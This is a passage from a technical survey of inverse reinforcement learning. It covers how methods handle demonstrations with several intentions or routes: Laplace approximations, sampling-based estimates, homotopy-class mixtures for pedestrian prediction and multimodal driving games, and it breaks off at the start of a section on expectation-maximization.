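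Methods that fit several costs do not always distinguish what a person wanted from the strategy they used. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) object that standard methods assume all the demonstrations share a goal. They instead give each "behavioural mode" its own reward, and a mode can reflect either a goal or a strategy. People who pass a table on the left and people who pass it on the right could therefore receive different costs. This does no harm while both sides are open, but if someone pushes the table against the left-hand wall, a cost that includes a preference for the left will favour a blocked route.

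### Why one setting may not decide

Suppose thousands of people have now driven the same road, half of them at about 20 and half at about 30. One explanation is that drivers have two different intentions, with costs $(v-20)^2/2$ and $(v-30)^2/2$. Another is that they all share one cost with minima near 20 and 30, perhaps because the car rattles at around 25 and they don't mind whether they drive slower or faster than that. If the shared cost is $-\log p(v)$, both explanations assign the same probability to every speed. More recordings from the same road cannot distinguish the two explanations unless the recordings show which drives came from the same person.

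The same behaviour can be optimal for many more than two rewards. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) consider a demonstrator in a known environment who values randomness in a way that leads to maximum-entropy behaviour. They prove that if a policy gives every action some probability, then for every possible assignment of long-term values to the states there is a reward that makes the policy optimal. With 10 states and 3 actions, the reward consists of 30 numbers and the policy determines only 20, leaving 10 free. If we record only what people do in each state, the pooled behaviour of people with different intentions is also a policy of this kind, so a single reward can always account for it.

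Some of this freedom is harmless, as when two rewards differ only by a constant. Other differences change which behaviour is optimal, but *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that they may do so only in states that never occurred in the demonstrations. Rawat and Rust add that rewards that produce identical behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another where actions have different consequences.

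### What a changed environment adds

Fitting the car with a limiter that holds it to 25 metres per second would distinguish the two explanations, and a few dozen recordings would be enough. If all drivers share the cost with two minima, the limiter puts the faster minimum out of reach, so almost everyone drives at about 20 metres per second and only about 3 in 100,000 exceed 24. If there are two intentions, the hurried drivers still want to drive at 30 and get as close as they can, so nearly half of all drivers travel at between 24 and 25.

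A limiter set at 40 would be less informative because it would affect almost nobody under either explanation. The test also assumes that people's costs stay the same when the environment changes, which is doubtful if, for example, drivers resent the limiter. Repairing the rattle would be a gentler experiment. If the rattle was the only reason for avoiding 25, people should start driving at that speed, whereas two groups with real preferences for 20 and 30 would keep driving at those speeds.

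Economists have studied the same problem for choices from a menu. When there are finitely many options, the maximum-entropy model is their multinomial logit, in which a person picks option $u$ from a set $S$ with probability $w(u)/\sum_{v \in S} w(v)$, where the weight $w(u)$ corresponds to $\exp(-\mathrm{cost}(u))$. Removing an option raises the probabilities of all the others by the same factor, which is why the model with a shared cost moves displaced drivers to 20. Tang (2020), in *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits*, notes that critics find this property too restrictive and that mixtures of logits avoid it.

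Results on recovering such mixtures are fairly encouraging. Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2018), in *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, show that if the two types of people are equally common, choices from sets of two and three options determine both types' weights, but choices between pairs alone do not. Tang extends the analysis to unequal proportions and finds that recovery can fail only in a negligible set of cases. Xiaomin Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove a similar result that also covers pairwise choices. All of this work assumes exactly two types, and the learner has to see the same population choose from different sets.

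For sequences of decisions, Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments determine a single demonstrator's reward up to a constant. This also suggests a test for whether one reward is enough. In the example with 10 states and 3 actions, two environments supply 40 equations for 30 unknowns, so if the demonstrators have two intentions, usually no reward will satisfy every equation. The test requires checking each environment separately, because a single linear cost fitted to both at once only has to match the average features overall, and could do so with opposite errors in the two environments.

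Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many environments a learner needs if it can choose them. The number grows only logarithmically if the learner can freely decide what each action does. More realistically, it must pick from a fixed list, and a greedy choice is then nearly as good as the best one. Sometimes no experiment is necessary because conditions already vary. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions changes in friction and object mass, so recordings from dry and icy days might already contain the variation the learner needs.

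As with the walkers, it also helps to know who made each recording. Drivers who share a cost with two equal minima and choose afresh each day will usually switch at least once in three drives, while drivers with different intentions rarely will. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) uses repeated choices to recover hidden types of decision maker, and requires at least three choices from each person that are independent given the person's type. The types there differ in which options they have available, so consistent behaviour need not reflect a preference.

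It may be simpler to ask people to compare alternatives. According to the 2022 primer, this can avoid the ambiguity but takes more effort from them. For example, somebody who normally drives at 20 could be asked whether they would rather drive at 25 or 30. The answer is 25 under a cautious driver's cost and 30 under the shared cost.

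## Local Gaussian approximations in continuous inverse optimal control

The examples so far reduced each walk or drive to one number, so a short numerical integral gives the partition function. It is much harder to compute for whole trajectories, and Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, call it the main computational challenge of the maximum-entropy approach. Ziebart and colleagues could compute it exactly because a road network has finitely many states, which dynamic programming can work through one step at a time. Dividing a continuous space into cells allows the same calculation only in a few dimensions. With 100 cells for each joint angle, a robot arm with seven joints has $10^{14}$ configurations, even without counting joint velocities. The learner also has to repeat the calculation whenever it changes the weights, because $Z$ depends on them.

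Uniform random sampling doesn't help much in estimating $Z$. A walk made of 60 small movements on a plane is a point in 120 dimensions, and almost every point in that space is a jittery path with a very high cost. The paths that contribute most to $Z$ occupy a tiny part of the space.

### One Gaussian for each demonstration

Levine and Koltun avoid the global integral by considering only the immediate surroundings of each demonstration. They write in rewards, so $r$ here is minus the cost. They also assume that each action has a certain result, which means that the starting state and the sequence of actions $u$ determine the whole trajectory. If $r(u)$ is its total reward, the exact model is

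$$P(u) = \frac{e^{r(u)}}{\int e^{r(\tilde u)}\,d\tilde u}$$

They replace the reward inside the integral with its second-order Taylor expansion around the demonstration:

$$r(\tilde u) \approx r(u) + (\tilde u-u)^\top g + \tfrac12(\tilde u-u)^\top H(\tilde u-u)$$

The gradient $g$ is the slope of the total reward at the demonstrated actions, and the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, is its curvature there. The factor $e^{r(u)}$ now appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The remaining integral is Gaussian. Writing $\delta$ for $\tilde u - u$ and $d$ for the number of values in $u$, and completing the square, gives

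$$\int e^{\delta^\top g + \frac12\delta^\top H\delta}\,d\delta = e^{-\frac12 g^\top H^{-1}g}\,(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|-H|^{-1/2}$$

This is finite only if the reward curves downwards in every direction. The logarithm of its reciprocal is the approximate log-likelihood:

$$\log P(u) \approx \tfrac12 g^\top H^{-1}g + \tfrac12\log|-H| - \tfrac d2\log 2\pi$$

(The paper's final formula has $|H|$, but the derivation requires $|-H|$, which appears in the line above.) The first term is zero when the demonstration is exactly at a peak of the reward and negative when it is on a slope. The second term is larger for sharper peaks. Fitting therefore favors weights that put every demonstration near the top of a steep local peak.

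This formula is also the log-density, at $u$, of a Gaussian with mean $u - H^{-1}g$ and covariance $(-H)^{-1}$. Levine and Koltun add up the log-likelihoods of the demonstrations, each of which has its own $g$ and $H$, and so its own Gaussian. A walk to the left of the table and a walk to the right each get a Gaussian on their own side, and the calculation never averages the two paths.

### Two peaks and a valley

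A reward with two equal peaks shows what this approximation keeps and what it loses. Let $y$ be a walker's sideways offset at the table, and let

$$r(y) = -k(y^2-1)^2$$

The slope is $-4ky(y^2-1)$ and the curvature is $4k - 12ky^2$, which is $-8k$ at the two peaks and $+4k$ at the midpoint. Setting $k = 12.5$ gives each peak a spread of about 0.1, as in the earlier obstacle example.

| Demonstrated offset | Slope | Curvature | Local Gaussian |
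| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $-1$ | 0 | $-100$ | Centre $-1$, standard deviation 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | $+50$ | None |
| 0.9 | 8.55 | $-71.5$ | Centre 1.02, standard deviation 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | $-100$ | Centre 1, standard deviation 0.10 |

The slope is zero at the midpoint, but the midpoint is a local minimum. The quadratic approximation there rises in both directions, so its exponential has no finite integral and the likelihood is undefined. The same is true at any offset within 0.58 of the centre. If somebody climbs over the table, this is very unlikely under the exact model, but the local likelihood is undefined for every positive $k$, including the value that describes everyone else.

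Levine and Koltun run into this problem at the start of fitting, when the weights are still poor and many demonstrations may lie in valleys. They add a dummy feature with zero slope and a curvature of $-1$ in every direction, double its weight until all the demonstrations lie on peaks, and then gradually reduce the weight to zero. This gets the optimization started, but it doesn't help with a demonstration that lies in a valley under the right reward.

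At the centre of each peak, the local Gaussian has a density of $\sqrt{8k/2\pi}$, or 3.99, about twice the true density of 1.96. It is too high because half the probability lies on the other side of the table, which the local expansion leaves out. (The ratio is 2.03 instead of exactly 2 because the peaks aren't perfectly quadratic.) When the peaks are symmetric, the error adds about $\log 2$ to every log-likelihood whatever the value of $k$, and adding a constant doesn't move the maximum.

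### What the missing peak does to the weights

More generally, if the peaks are well separated and roughly quadratic,

$$\log P(y) \approx \log P_{\text{local}}(y) + \log \pi(\theta)$$

where $\pi(\theta)$ is the share of the model's total probability that lies on the demonstrator's own route. The local likelihood omits the last term, and that term is the one that would make the model's shares agree with how often people took each route.

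To see the effect, add a feature that lets the reward favour one side:

$$r(y) = -k(y^2-1)^2 + by$$

A positive $b$ favours the right. Suppose that 70 of 100 walkers pass at exactly $+1$ and 30 at exactly $-1$, with $k$ fixed at 12.5. The exact maximum-entropy fit gives $b \approx 0.43$, which predicts that about 70% of walkers will pass on the right. In the local likelihood, the slope at both offsets is $b$ and the curvature is $-100$, so each demonstration contributes $-b^2/200$. This is largest at $b = 0$, so the fitted model predicts an even split.

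Giving the walkers a realistic scatter of 0.1 makes the estimate worse. This reward's curvature changes across each peak, so the expansions place their Gaussians about 0.02 too far from the table on average. The fit compensates on each side with a pull towards the other side. These pulls would cancel if equal numbers of walkers took each side, but a 70:30 split gives $b \approx -0.7$, a preference for the side that fewer people took.

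So the method learns little from how often people take each route, and may even learn the wrong thing from it. But because $r(u)$ cancels, a demonstration on a poor route doesn't count as evidence that the route is good, so the method can still learn from a skilled driver who takes one.

Levine and Koltun tested this with computer-generated demonstrations on a plane, where the true reward had a peak in the centre surrounded by four pits. Some demonstrations followed the best path from their starting point. Others came from an optimizer that started with random actions and stopped at the nearest local optimum. They judged each learned reward by the best paths it produced from 32 new starting points. Given only locally optimal demonstrations, their method still converged to the correct policy, but the earlier maximum-entropy method did not, however many examples it received. Part of the earlier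 method's error came from the grid on which it ran, so the comparison probably overstates the harm of assuming that people choose the best route. Levine and Koltun concede that when demonstrations really are globally optimal, a method that uses this fact can learn more from each one.

### One set of weights for everyone

The fit can still average intentions when each demonstration has its own Gaussian. For the four drivers, the reward is quadratic, so the expansion is exact and the four local Gaussians are identical, again centred on 25 metres per second. The same happens at the table if the only features are $y$ and $y^2$, even though the expansions start on both sides. The routes stay separate only if the features allow the reward to have more than one peak.

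Levine and Koltun learned a separate reward for each of three styles that people demonstrated in a driving simulator: aggressive (cutting off other cars), evasive (driving fast but keeping clear of other cars) and tailgating. The aggressive reward was high in front of other cars, and the evasive one was low near them. On test drives, the aggressive and evasive rewards produced average speeds within 1 km/h of the human ones, but the tailgating reward produced driving that was about 18 km/h too slow. In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) fit one reward to many real drivers and acknowledge that it is "essentially an averaged result". The local likelihood can also be used in a mixture with several sets of weights.

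A robot using the learned reward must again choose a route. Byravan, Monfort and colleagues (2015), in *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation*, point out that a robot in a new situation has no demonstration to expand around, and that a poor starting path can lead to a movement people would find unacceptable. Their attempts to learn costs for a seven-joint arm by matching features with locally optimized paths failed to converge. They expected similar trouble from Levine and Koltun's method but didn't test it. They instead learned the cost on a coarse graph of 210,000 arm positions, where they could compare whole routes, and then smoothed the chosen path.

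### Sampling near the demonstrations

Sampling can replace the expansion. If we draw $M$ trajectories $x_j$ from a distribution $q$, then

$$Z \approx \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp(-\mathrm{cost}(x_j))}{q(x_j)}$$

Dividing by $q$, called importance weighting, corrects for the sampler producing some trajectories more often than others. In *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013) draw their samples near the demonstrations. Like Levine and Koltun, they assume only that the demonstrations are locally optimal. If the samples for a walk on the left all stay on the left, the estimate of $Z$ omits the same peak as the Laplace approximation.

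Pooling the samples from both sides restores the missing peak, but the samples need importance weights for the two peaks to be compared correctly. With 70 walkers on the right, 30 on the left and the same number of samples around each walker, 70% of the samples fall on the right. An unweighted fit can match the uneven split with $b = 0$, because the samples are already split the same way. According to Finn and colleagues, Kalakrishnan and colleagues suggested dropping the weights, which makes the likelihood inconsistent.

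Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) argue in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* that local samples may also omit other informative alternatives. In their tests, a path-integral method of this kind with 20 noisy variations of the demonstration failed to learn to avoid obstacles. They attribute the failure to two features that had opposing effects, so it isn't clean evidence against local sampling. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces*, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011) add the best trajectory under the current cost to the set after every round, which can bring in a distant route if the optimizer finds it.

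Finn and colleagues adapt the sampler. They can start with one Gaussian fitted to all the demonstrations, which for our walkers would be centred on the table. This Gaussian is inefficient but still usable as a sampler, because it covers both sides and the weights correct for its mismatch with the model. Later rounds are riskier because each one moves a Gaussian sampler closer to the model by reducing the reverse divergence, which favours covering one peak well. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) warns that the estimate of $Z$ can have very high variance if the sampler misses some low-cost trajectories. Finn and colleagues keep the samples from earlier rounds and add the demonstrations, which should reduce this risk.

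The learned cost functions still explained the demonstrations only locally. When a robot had to pour almonds into a cup in a new position, a policy trained together with the cost function succeeded 84.7% of the time, while one trained afterwards on the finished cost function succeeded 34%.

### Langevin sampling

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, generate trajectories from the model by repeatedly adjusting a sequence of actions:

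$$u_{s+1} = u_s - \frac{\delta^2}{2}\nabla \mathrm{cost}(u_s) + \delta z_s$$

Here $\delta$ is the step size and $z_s$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient moves the actions towards lower cost, and the noise keeps them from settling at the minimum. This procedure is called Langevin dynamics, and with enough small steps it produces trajectories with nearly the right probabilities. The learner compares their features with those of the demonstrations, adjusts the cost and samples again, all without computing $Z$.

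Xu and colleagues compared this with the Laplace method on recordings of highway driving, using 64 Langevin steps. The table gives the root-mean-square distance in metres between predicted and actual positions.

| Method | Massachusetts highway, after 3 s | US-101, after 4 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant velocity | 1.02 | 4.92 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.99 | 4.53 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.64 | 1.86 |
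| Gradient descent, no noise | 0.66 | 2.14 |
| Standard trajectory optimizer, no noise | 0.79 | 1.87 |

The Laplace method predicted hardly better than assuming that cars keep a constant velocity. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the approximation being inaccurate for complex cost functions, and say that the noise in Langevin sampling helps it avoid poor local solutions. Their results suggest that the noise contributed little, since on each road the error of one of the versions without noise was within 3 centimetres of the full method's. The error measure compares each prediction with the one path the driver took, so it can't show whether the sampler found more than one good route.

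When two routes are well separated, 64 steps are far too few for samples to move between them. In the double-peak example with $k = 12.5$ and $b = 0$, the cost function is 12.5 higher at the midpoint than at either peak. With a step size of 0.05, a standard estimate gives roughly ten million steps per crossing of this barrier. The starting points therefore determine how many samples end up on each side.

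Starting the samples at the demonstrations is common for models of this kind. *Wormholes Improve Contrastive Divergence* (Welling, Mnih and Hinton, 2003) explains that short runs from the data often work well, but can't give widely separated modes the correct relative energies, or costs, because the samples don't move between them. For our walkers, 70% of the samples would start on the right and stay there. The simulated split would match the demonstrated one whatever the value of $b$, so fitting would not adjust $b$.

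Xu and colleagues instead start from driving straight ahead. For the walkers, this corresponds to an offset of 0, on top of the barrier. Samples that start there go left or right mostly by chance. For 70% of them to go right, $b$ has to rise to about 3.7, but an exact calculation with that value would put more than 99.9% of people on the right.

Welling and colleagues' remedy is to add long-range moves based on the data, which would let a sample jump from one side of the table to the other without crossing the middle. If the routes are known, a learner can also sample within each one separately and then compare the routes' total probabilities.

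## A shared cost with a separate distribution for each route

Kretzschmar and colleagues apply this approach to pedestrians. They group walks by route, fit a maximum-entropy distribution within each route, and use a second maximum-entropy model to predict which route people choose. The same cost weights apply to every route, so the model can represent paths on either side of a table separately without attributing different preferences to the people who took them.

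### Homotopy classes

Two trajectories with the same start and end belong to the same homotopy class if we can bend one into the other without a collision. Two walks that pass the table on the left, one clearing its corner by 40 centimetres and the other by 55, are in the same class. A walk that passes on the left and one that passes on the right are in different classes, because bending one into the other would drag it through the table.

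Other people, like obstacles, divide the possible trajectories into classes. Kretzschmar and colleagues therefore represent an encounter as a composite trajectory, which contains everyone's movements. Two people who approach each other in a corridor can pass on the right or on the left. These are different classes because gradually changing one into the other must produce a composite trajectory in which the two people collide. If each person can also pass a pillar on either side, the encounter has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes, not counting trajectories that circle the pillar or the other person.

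A program can recognize the class from winding angles. It draws a line from the pillar to the walker and adds up the line's small rotations as the walker moves. Given the start and end, every direct walk on the same side produces the same total, and a walk on the other side differs from it by 360°. For two people, the line joins one to the other. (Equal angles don't quite guarantee the same class. Someone could circle pillar A clockwise, then pillar B clockwise, then A anticlockwise and B anticlockwise. The angles would cancel, but no amount of bending would straighten the path. Kuderer (2015), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation*, a thesis on the same family of models, distinguishes homotopy from homology, the coarser grouping that winding angles identify. Pedestrians rarely make the difference matter.)

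### The mixture

If $\psi$ is the class that contains trajectory $x$, the model is

$$p(x) = P(\psi)\,p(x\mid\psi), \qquad p(x\mid\psi) = \frac{\exp(-\theta^\top f(x))}{Z_\psi(\theta)}$$

This is a mixture with one component for each class. Each trajectory belongs to only one class, so the usual sum over components has a single non-zero term. The weights $\theta$ are the same in every class, but $Z_\psi$ integrates over the trajectories in class $\psi$ alone. The choice of class has its own features $h$ and weights $\eta$:

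$$P(\psi) = \frac{\exp(-\eta^\top h(\psi))}{\sum_{\psi'}\exp(-\eta^\top h(\psi'))}$$

One feature in $h$ records the sides on which people pass each other, so the model can learn a local custom. Another counts how often someone walks through the middle of a group. A third is the cost of the best trajectory in the class.

In an ordinary maximum-entropy model, $\theta$ alone determines the share of people on each route, but this model can fit that share separately. Suppose people in a symmetrical corridor pass on the right in 70 of 100 encounters, and code right as $+1$ and left as $-1$. Matching the average of this code gives a weight of about $-0.42$ on side and a 70% prediction for the right, whatever the value of $\theta$. Now suppose a box on the right raises the cost of the best trajectory there by 2, and the weight on that cost is 1. With the weight on side unchanged, the odds of passing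 on the right fall by a factor of $e^2$, and the prediction drops to 24%.

Separating the choice of route also removes the ordinary model's bias towards the side of the table with more floor space. With these features, extra floor space makes a side more likely to be chosen only if it lowers the cost of the best path on that side.

### Fitting the two sets of weights

Kretzschmar and colleagues represent each person's path as a cubic spline, a chain of cubic curves fixed by the person's position and velocity at a series of times. This reduces a continuous walk to a finite list of numbers and makes speeds and accelerations easy to calculate. The cost features are five quantities, each summed over everyone in the encounter: travel time, squared velocity, squared acceleration, and the inverse squared distances to other people and to the nearest obstacle.

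The algorithm must find the routes before it can sample within them. It uses a Voronoi diagram, the set of points on the floor whose two nearest obstacles are equally far away. The diagram runs down the middle of every gap, so its branching points and the lines between them form a graph of the ways through the room. Each path through the graph that visits no point twice corresponds to one homotopy class, and a standard search finds the $k$ shortest paths. A room with $o$ obstacles produces at most $2o$ branching points and $3o$ lines, so this step takes little compute.

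These routes don't account for other people. The algorithm therefore looks for pairs of people who come close to each other, adds a version in which they pass on the other side, and repeats until it has dealt with every potential conflict. It then adjusts the spline in each class to find the trajectory with the lowest cost, and starts a sampling chain from that trajectory.

The two weight updates have the same form as the usual maximum-entropy gradient, expected features minus observed ones:

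$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac1n\sum_i\Big(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid\psi_i]-f(x_i)\Big), \qquad \Delta\eta \propto \frac1n\sum_i\Big(\mathbb{E}_P[h(\psi)]-h(\psi_i)\Big)$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the class of demonstration $x_i$, and the expectations are taken in the situation where that demonstration took place. The update to $\theta$ compares a walk only with other walks on the same route, so a good walk on a poor route doesn't count as evidence that the route is good. The same is true of Levine and Koltun's local likelihood, but here the samples can cover the whole route.

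### One sampling chain for each route

The sampler is Hybrid Monte Carlo, also called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It treats a trajectory as a particle on a landscape whose height is the cost. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion, and then accepts or rejects its final position to correct for errors in the simulation. The particle can travel much further in one move than in a Langevin step, but it still needs enough energy to get over any ridge in its way.

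In the earlier example with two peaks of probability, the cost at the centre of the table is 12.5 higher than on either side. A particle at the lowest point on one side needs a momentum of at least 5 to cross, but the sampler draws momenta with a standard deviation of 1. A draw that large occurs about once in 1.7 million. From a typical starting point the odds are perhaps ten times better, but crossings are still too rare to be practical. The barrier is even higher in the pedestrian model, where the inverse squared distances make the cost grow without limit as two people approach contact.

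Kretzschmar and colleagues note that a single chain would in theory explore every class eventually, but is unlikely to do so in reasonable time. In practice, its samples would reflect only the features of the route it started on. With a chain in every class, no chain has to cross the high-cost region between routes, and the second model supplies the probability of each route.

### Why point masses were not enough

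The method did not originally use sampling. In *Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories for Socially Compliant Navigation*, Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2012) estimated the expected features by replacing the distribution with point masses at its modes, so the best trajectory on each route represented all the others on that route. Even with this approximation, they reported better predictions than the social forces method, a popular model in which goals attract pedestrians and obstacles repel them.

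People wobble around the best trajectory as they walk, which raises features such as squared acceleration. Suppose the best trajectory has an acceleration score of 1.0 on the direct route and 3.0 on a long detour. All the demonstrators take the direct route, but their wobbles raise their average score to 1.2. A model that puts a point mass on each route's best trajectory can match this average only by giving the detour a probability of 10%, although nobody took it. If the model instead has a distribution of trajectories for each route, samples from the direct route also wobble, so they can match the average without giving the detour any probability.

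Kretzschmar and colleagues describe this fault in the 2012 method, saying that it underestimates the feature values and so favours samples from very unlikely homotopy classes. A learner that finds all the right modes can still get their probabilities wrong if it ignores the scatter around them.

### Tests on pedestrians

Kretzschmar and colleagues used two datasets. For the first, they recorded four people for an hour with a motion-capture system in an area of about 11 by 8 metres. The participants read and memorized newspaper articles posted around the room and all walked to the next article at a signal, so they repeatedly had to avoid each other while thinking about something else. The recording produced 81 composite trajectories. The second dataset covers 12 minutes at a hotel entrance and contains 71 composite trajectories of three to five people.

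The researchers evaluated the model on each dataset with five-fold cross-validation. They compared it with the 2012 method, social forces, and reciprocal velocity obstacles, a rule-based method for mutual collision avoidance. They tuned the last two on the same features and gave every method the true destinations. The new model matched the features best, but they concede that this comparison favours it because the rule-based methods don't optimize feature matching directly. It also predicted positions most accurately on both datasets, over horizons of up to four seconds.

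To test whether the trajectories looked human, they showed ten people 40 animations each, drawn equally from recordings and three of the models.

| Source of the animation | Judged human |
| --- | --- |
| Recorded people | 79% |
| Mixture with sampling | 68% |
| 2012 method with point masses | 40% |
| Social forces | 35% |

The mixture's lead over the other two models was statistically significant. With about 100 judgements per row, its 11-point gap to the real recordings could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to show that viewers can't tell the mixture's output from the recordings.

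The comparison with the 2012 method is the informative one because that method also distinguishes routes but leaves out the scatter within each route. The two tests are good evidence for using sampling rather than point masses, but weaker evidence of how much the mixture itself contributes, because neither included the same model without separate routes.

### Driving a wheelchair

Sampling was too slow for a moving robot, so Kretzschmar and colleagues had a robotic wheelchair follow the best trajectory in the most likely class and replan up to five times a second. The wheelchair therefore follows one route at a time instead of steering between two. In one run, it predicted that a pedestrian would pass an obstacle on one side, but the pedestrian insisted on the other, so the wheelchair changed its route and gave way.

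They also compared their planner in simulation with one that used A*, a standard path search, and constant-velocity predictions for pedestrians. The ten scenarios came from recordings of two pedestrians avoiding a third in a hallway, and each planner in turn replaced the third person.

| Planner | Smallest distance to a pedestrian | Average speed | Time steps with no path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
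| Learned model | 0.34 m | 0.56 m/s | 0% |
| A*, 0.2 m margin | 0.16 m | 0.49 m/s | 1% |
| A*, 0.8 m margin | 0.38 m | 0.27 m/s | 60% |

A* either came uncomfortably close to the pedestrians or spent most of its time stuck. However, the recordings favor the learned model, because the two pedestrians had already made room for a real person, so a planner that assumed cooperation was bound to get it.

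### Too many routes, or no definition of one

Each pair of people can pass on two sides, so four people have 6 pairs and 64 combinations, and ten people have 45 pairs and about 35 trillion. Each obstacle that people can pass on either side multiplies the count again. Kretzschmar and colleagues keep only the shortest routes and consider only pairs who come close, assuming that a few classes hold most of the probability. This seems reasonable in an office corridor, but in a dense crowd nearly everyone comes close to someone. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2024) describes learning several people's rewards at once in such crowds as a problem that had remained intractable, and proposes a new maximum-entropy algorithm for it.

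The method also requires knowing what separates the routes, such as walls and furniture on a floor plan. For tasks without physical obstacles, *Transfer Reinforcement Learning across Homotopy Classes* (2021) generalizes the barrier to a set of states with large negative rewards, and applies the idea to a robot that feeds a person. This works if the engineer knows those states in advance, but when the demonstrations are collected to find out what people avoid, the barriers are part of what has to be learned.

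Clustering sampled trajectories can keep routes separate without any topology. *A Multimodal Stochastic Planning Approach for Navigation and Multi-Robot Coordination* (Gonzales, Oh and Moore, 2025) describes a planner that uses a mixture of Gaussians under a known cost. It samples trajectories, discards those that collide, sorts the rest into $K$ clusters by the positions they pass through, and improves each cluster separately. The usual version of the planner refits its distribution to the lowest-cost samples overall. If those all follow one of two routes, the planner loses the other in a single update, even though it might become the better route a few seconds later. Clustering prevents this, but someone has to choose $K$, and a cluster may not coincide with a homotopy class.

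### Several joint outcomes in an interaction

The pedestrian model assumes that everybody cooperates so that the whole group reaches its destinations comfortably. Kretzschmar and colleagues say this assumption would fail in an evacuation, where people pursue their own interests. In a game-theoretic model, each agent has its own cost, and the solutions are Nash equilibria, sets of plans in which no agent can lower its cost by changing only its own plan. When two cars merge into one lane, the game has two local equilibria, one for each car going first. These are joint modes because neither car can choose its part independently of the other.

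*Multimodal Maximum Entropy Dynamic Games* (So, Stachowicz and Theodorou, 2022) shows that the problem with local Gaussians also arises in dynamic games. A common method approximates the game with quadratic costs around one equilibrium, which gives every agent a Gaussian policy. An earlier paper had suggested that such policies could produce several modes, but in So et al.'s collision-avoidance test, the samples formed a single tube around one joint plan. Handling every combination of the agents' modes exactly takes on the order of $TA^N$ evaluations for $N$ agents with $A$ modes each over $T$ time steps.

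They avoid this by taking the point of view of one agent. The algorithm searches for several equilibria in parallel and assumes that the other agents have already settled on one. If $b_t(a)$ is the probability that they are following equilibrium $a$, each observed action $u$ updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(a) \propto \pi(u\mid a)\,b_t(a)$$

In a simulated race, a slower car in front tried to block a faster one that could overtake on either side. A planner that considered one equilibrium blocked the attack on one side, but kept predicting an attack on that side when the rear car went to the other. A planner that considered several equilibria blocked both attacks. The comparison covers only these two attacks, and So and colleagues give no guarantee that their search finds every equilibrium.

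While the front car was still unsure which of two attacks to expect, it planned a path down the middle of the track. This was a sensible way to average its responses to the two attacks, even though it looks like averaging bias, because the middle was free and staying there kept both blocks available. *MPOGames* (Drews et al., 2022) makes the same point with a pursuer that wants to stay near a target heading for either $-1$ or $+1$. The exact solution sends the pursuer close to 0, while a local approximation sends it to about $0.55$ on one side, as if the target could go only to that side.

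They also ran ten merges for each pairing of strategies on one-tenth-scale cars.

| One car | The other car | Successful merges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expects to yield | Expects to yield | 0 of 10 |
| Expects to go first | Expects to go first | 2 of 10 |
| Expects to go first | Expects to yield | 10 of 10 |
| Infers the other car's plan | Any strategy | 10 of 10 |

When both cars expected to yield, they stopped and waited for each other, and they collided only when both expected to go first. Inference prevented both the standoffs and the collisions. Hedging between the outcomes made the controls smoother than following the likelier one, but it could not raise the success rate, because following the likelier one already succeeded every time. The engineers supplied the costs and both equilibria, so these results don't show that a learner could recover them from recordings.

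### The same priorities on every route

Sharing cost weights between routes uses data efficiently, because walks on the left also help to estimate the cost on the right. However, it assumes that people care about the same things whichever way they go. Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018) do not make that assumption for cars joining a motorway in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They keep a separate model for the choice of route but fit different cost weights, and sometimes different features, to merging in front, merging behind, yielding and passing. They reason that a driver who merges behind may care more about comfort and less about speed.

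Sun and colleagues trained on 80 merges from a Californian motorway and tested on 54 others, using the Laplace likelihood within each class. Their method scored 0.205 on a measure that combines three kinds of prediction error, where lower is better, against 0.236 for a neural network and 0.255 for a hidden Markov model. The advantage came from fewer false alarms about aggressive driving and fewer missed dangers. Their method was the worst of the three on the component that measures the probability given to what the driver actually did, at 0.112 against 0.056 and 0.070. Its predicted paths were off by 0.62 metres on average. They did not test a version with shared weights, so it is unclear whether drivers' priorities differed between manoeuvres.

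Separate weights for each route don't give each intention its own cost. A driver who merges in front today and behind tomorrow contributes to two costs. Two drivers who both merge behind contribute to the same cost, even if one is hurried and the other cautious. The trajectories of the four drivers on the empty road are all in one homotopy class, so either kind of mixture would average their objectives.

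## Fitting several costs with expectation-maximization

We usually don't know which of the four drivers were cautious and which were in a hurry, or the cost that fits each pair, but knowing either would let us work out the other. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess at the two costs, uses them to estimate which driver belongs to which pair, refits the costs, and repeats. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) applied EM to demonstrations from people with different aims, and several later methods build on its version.

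### The two steps

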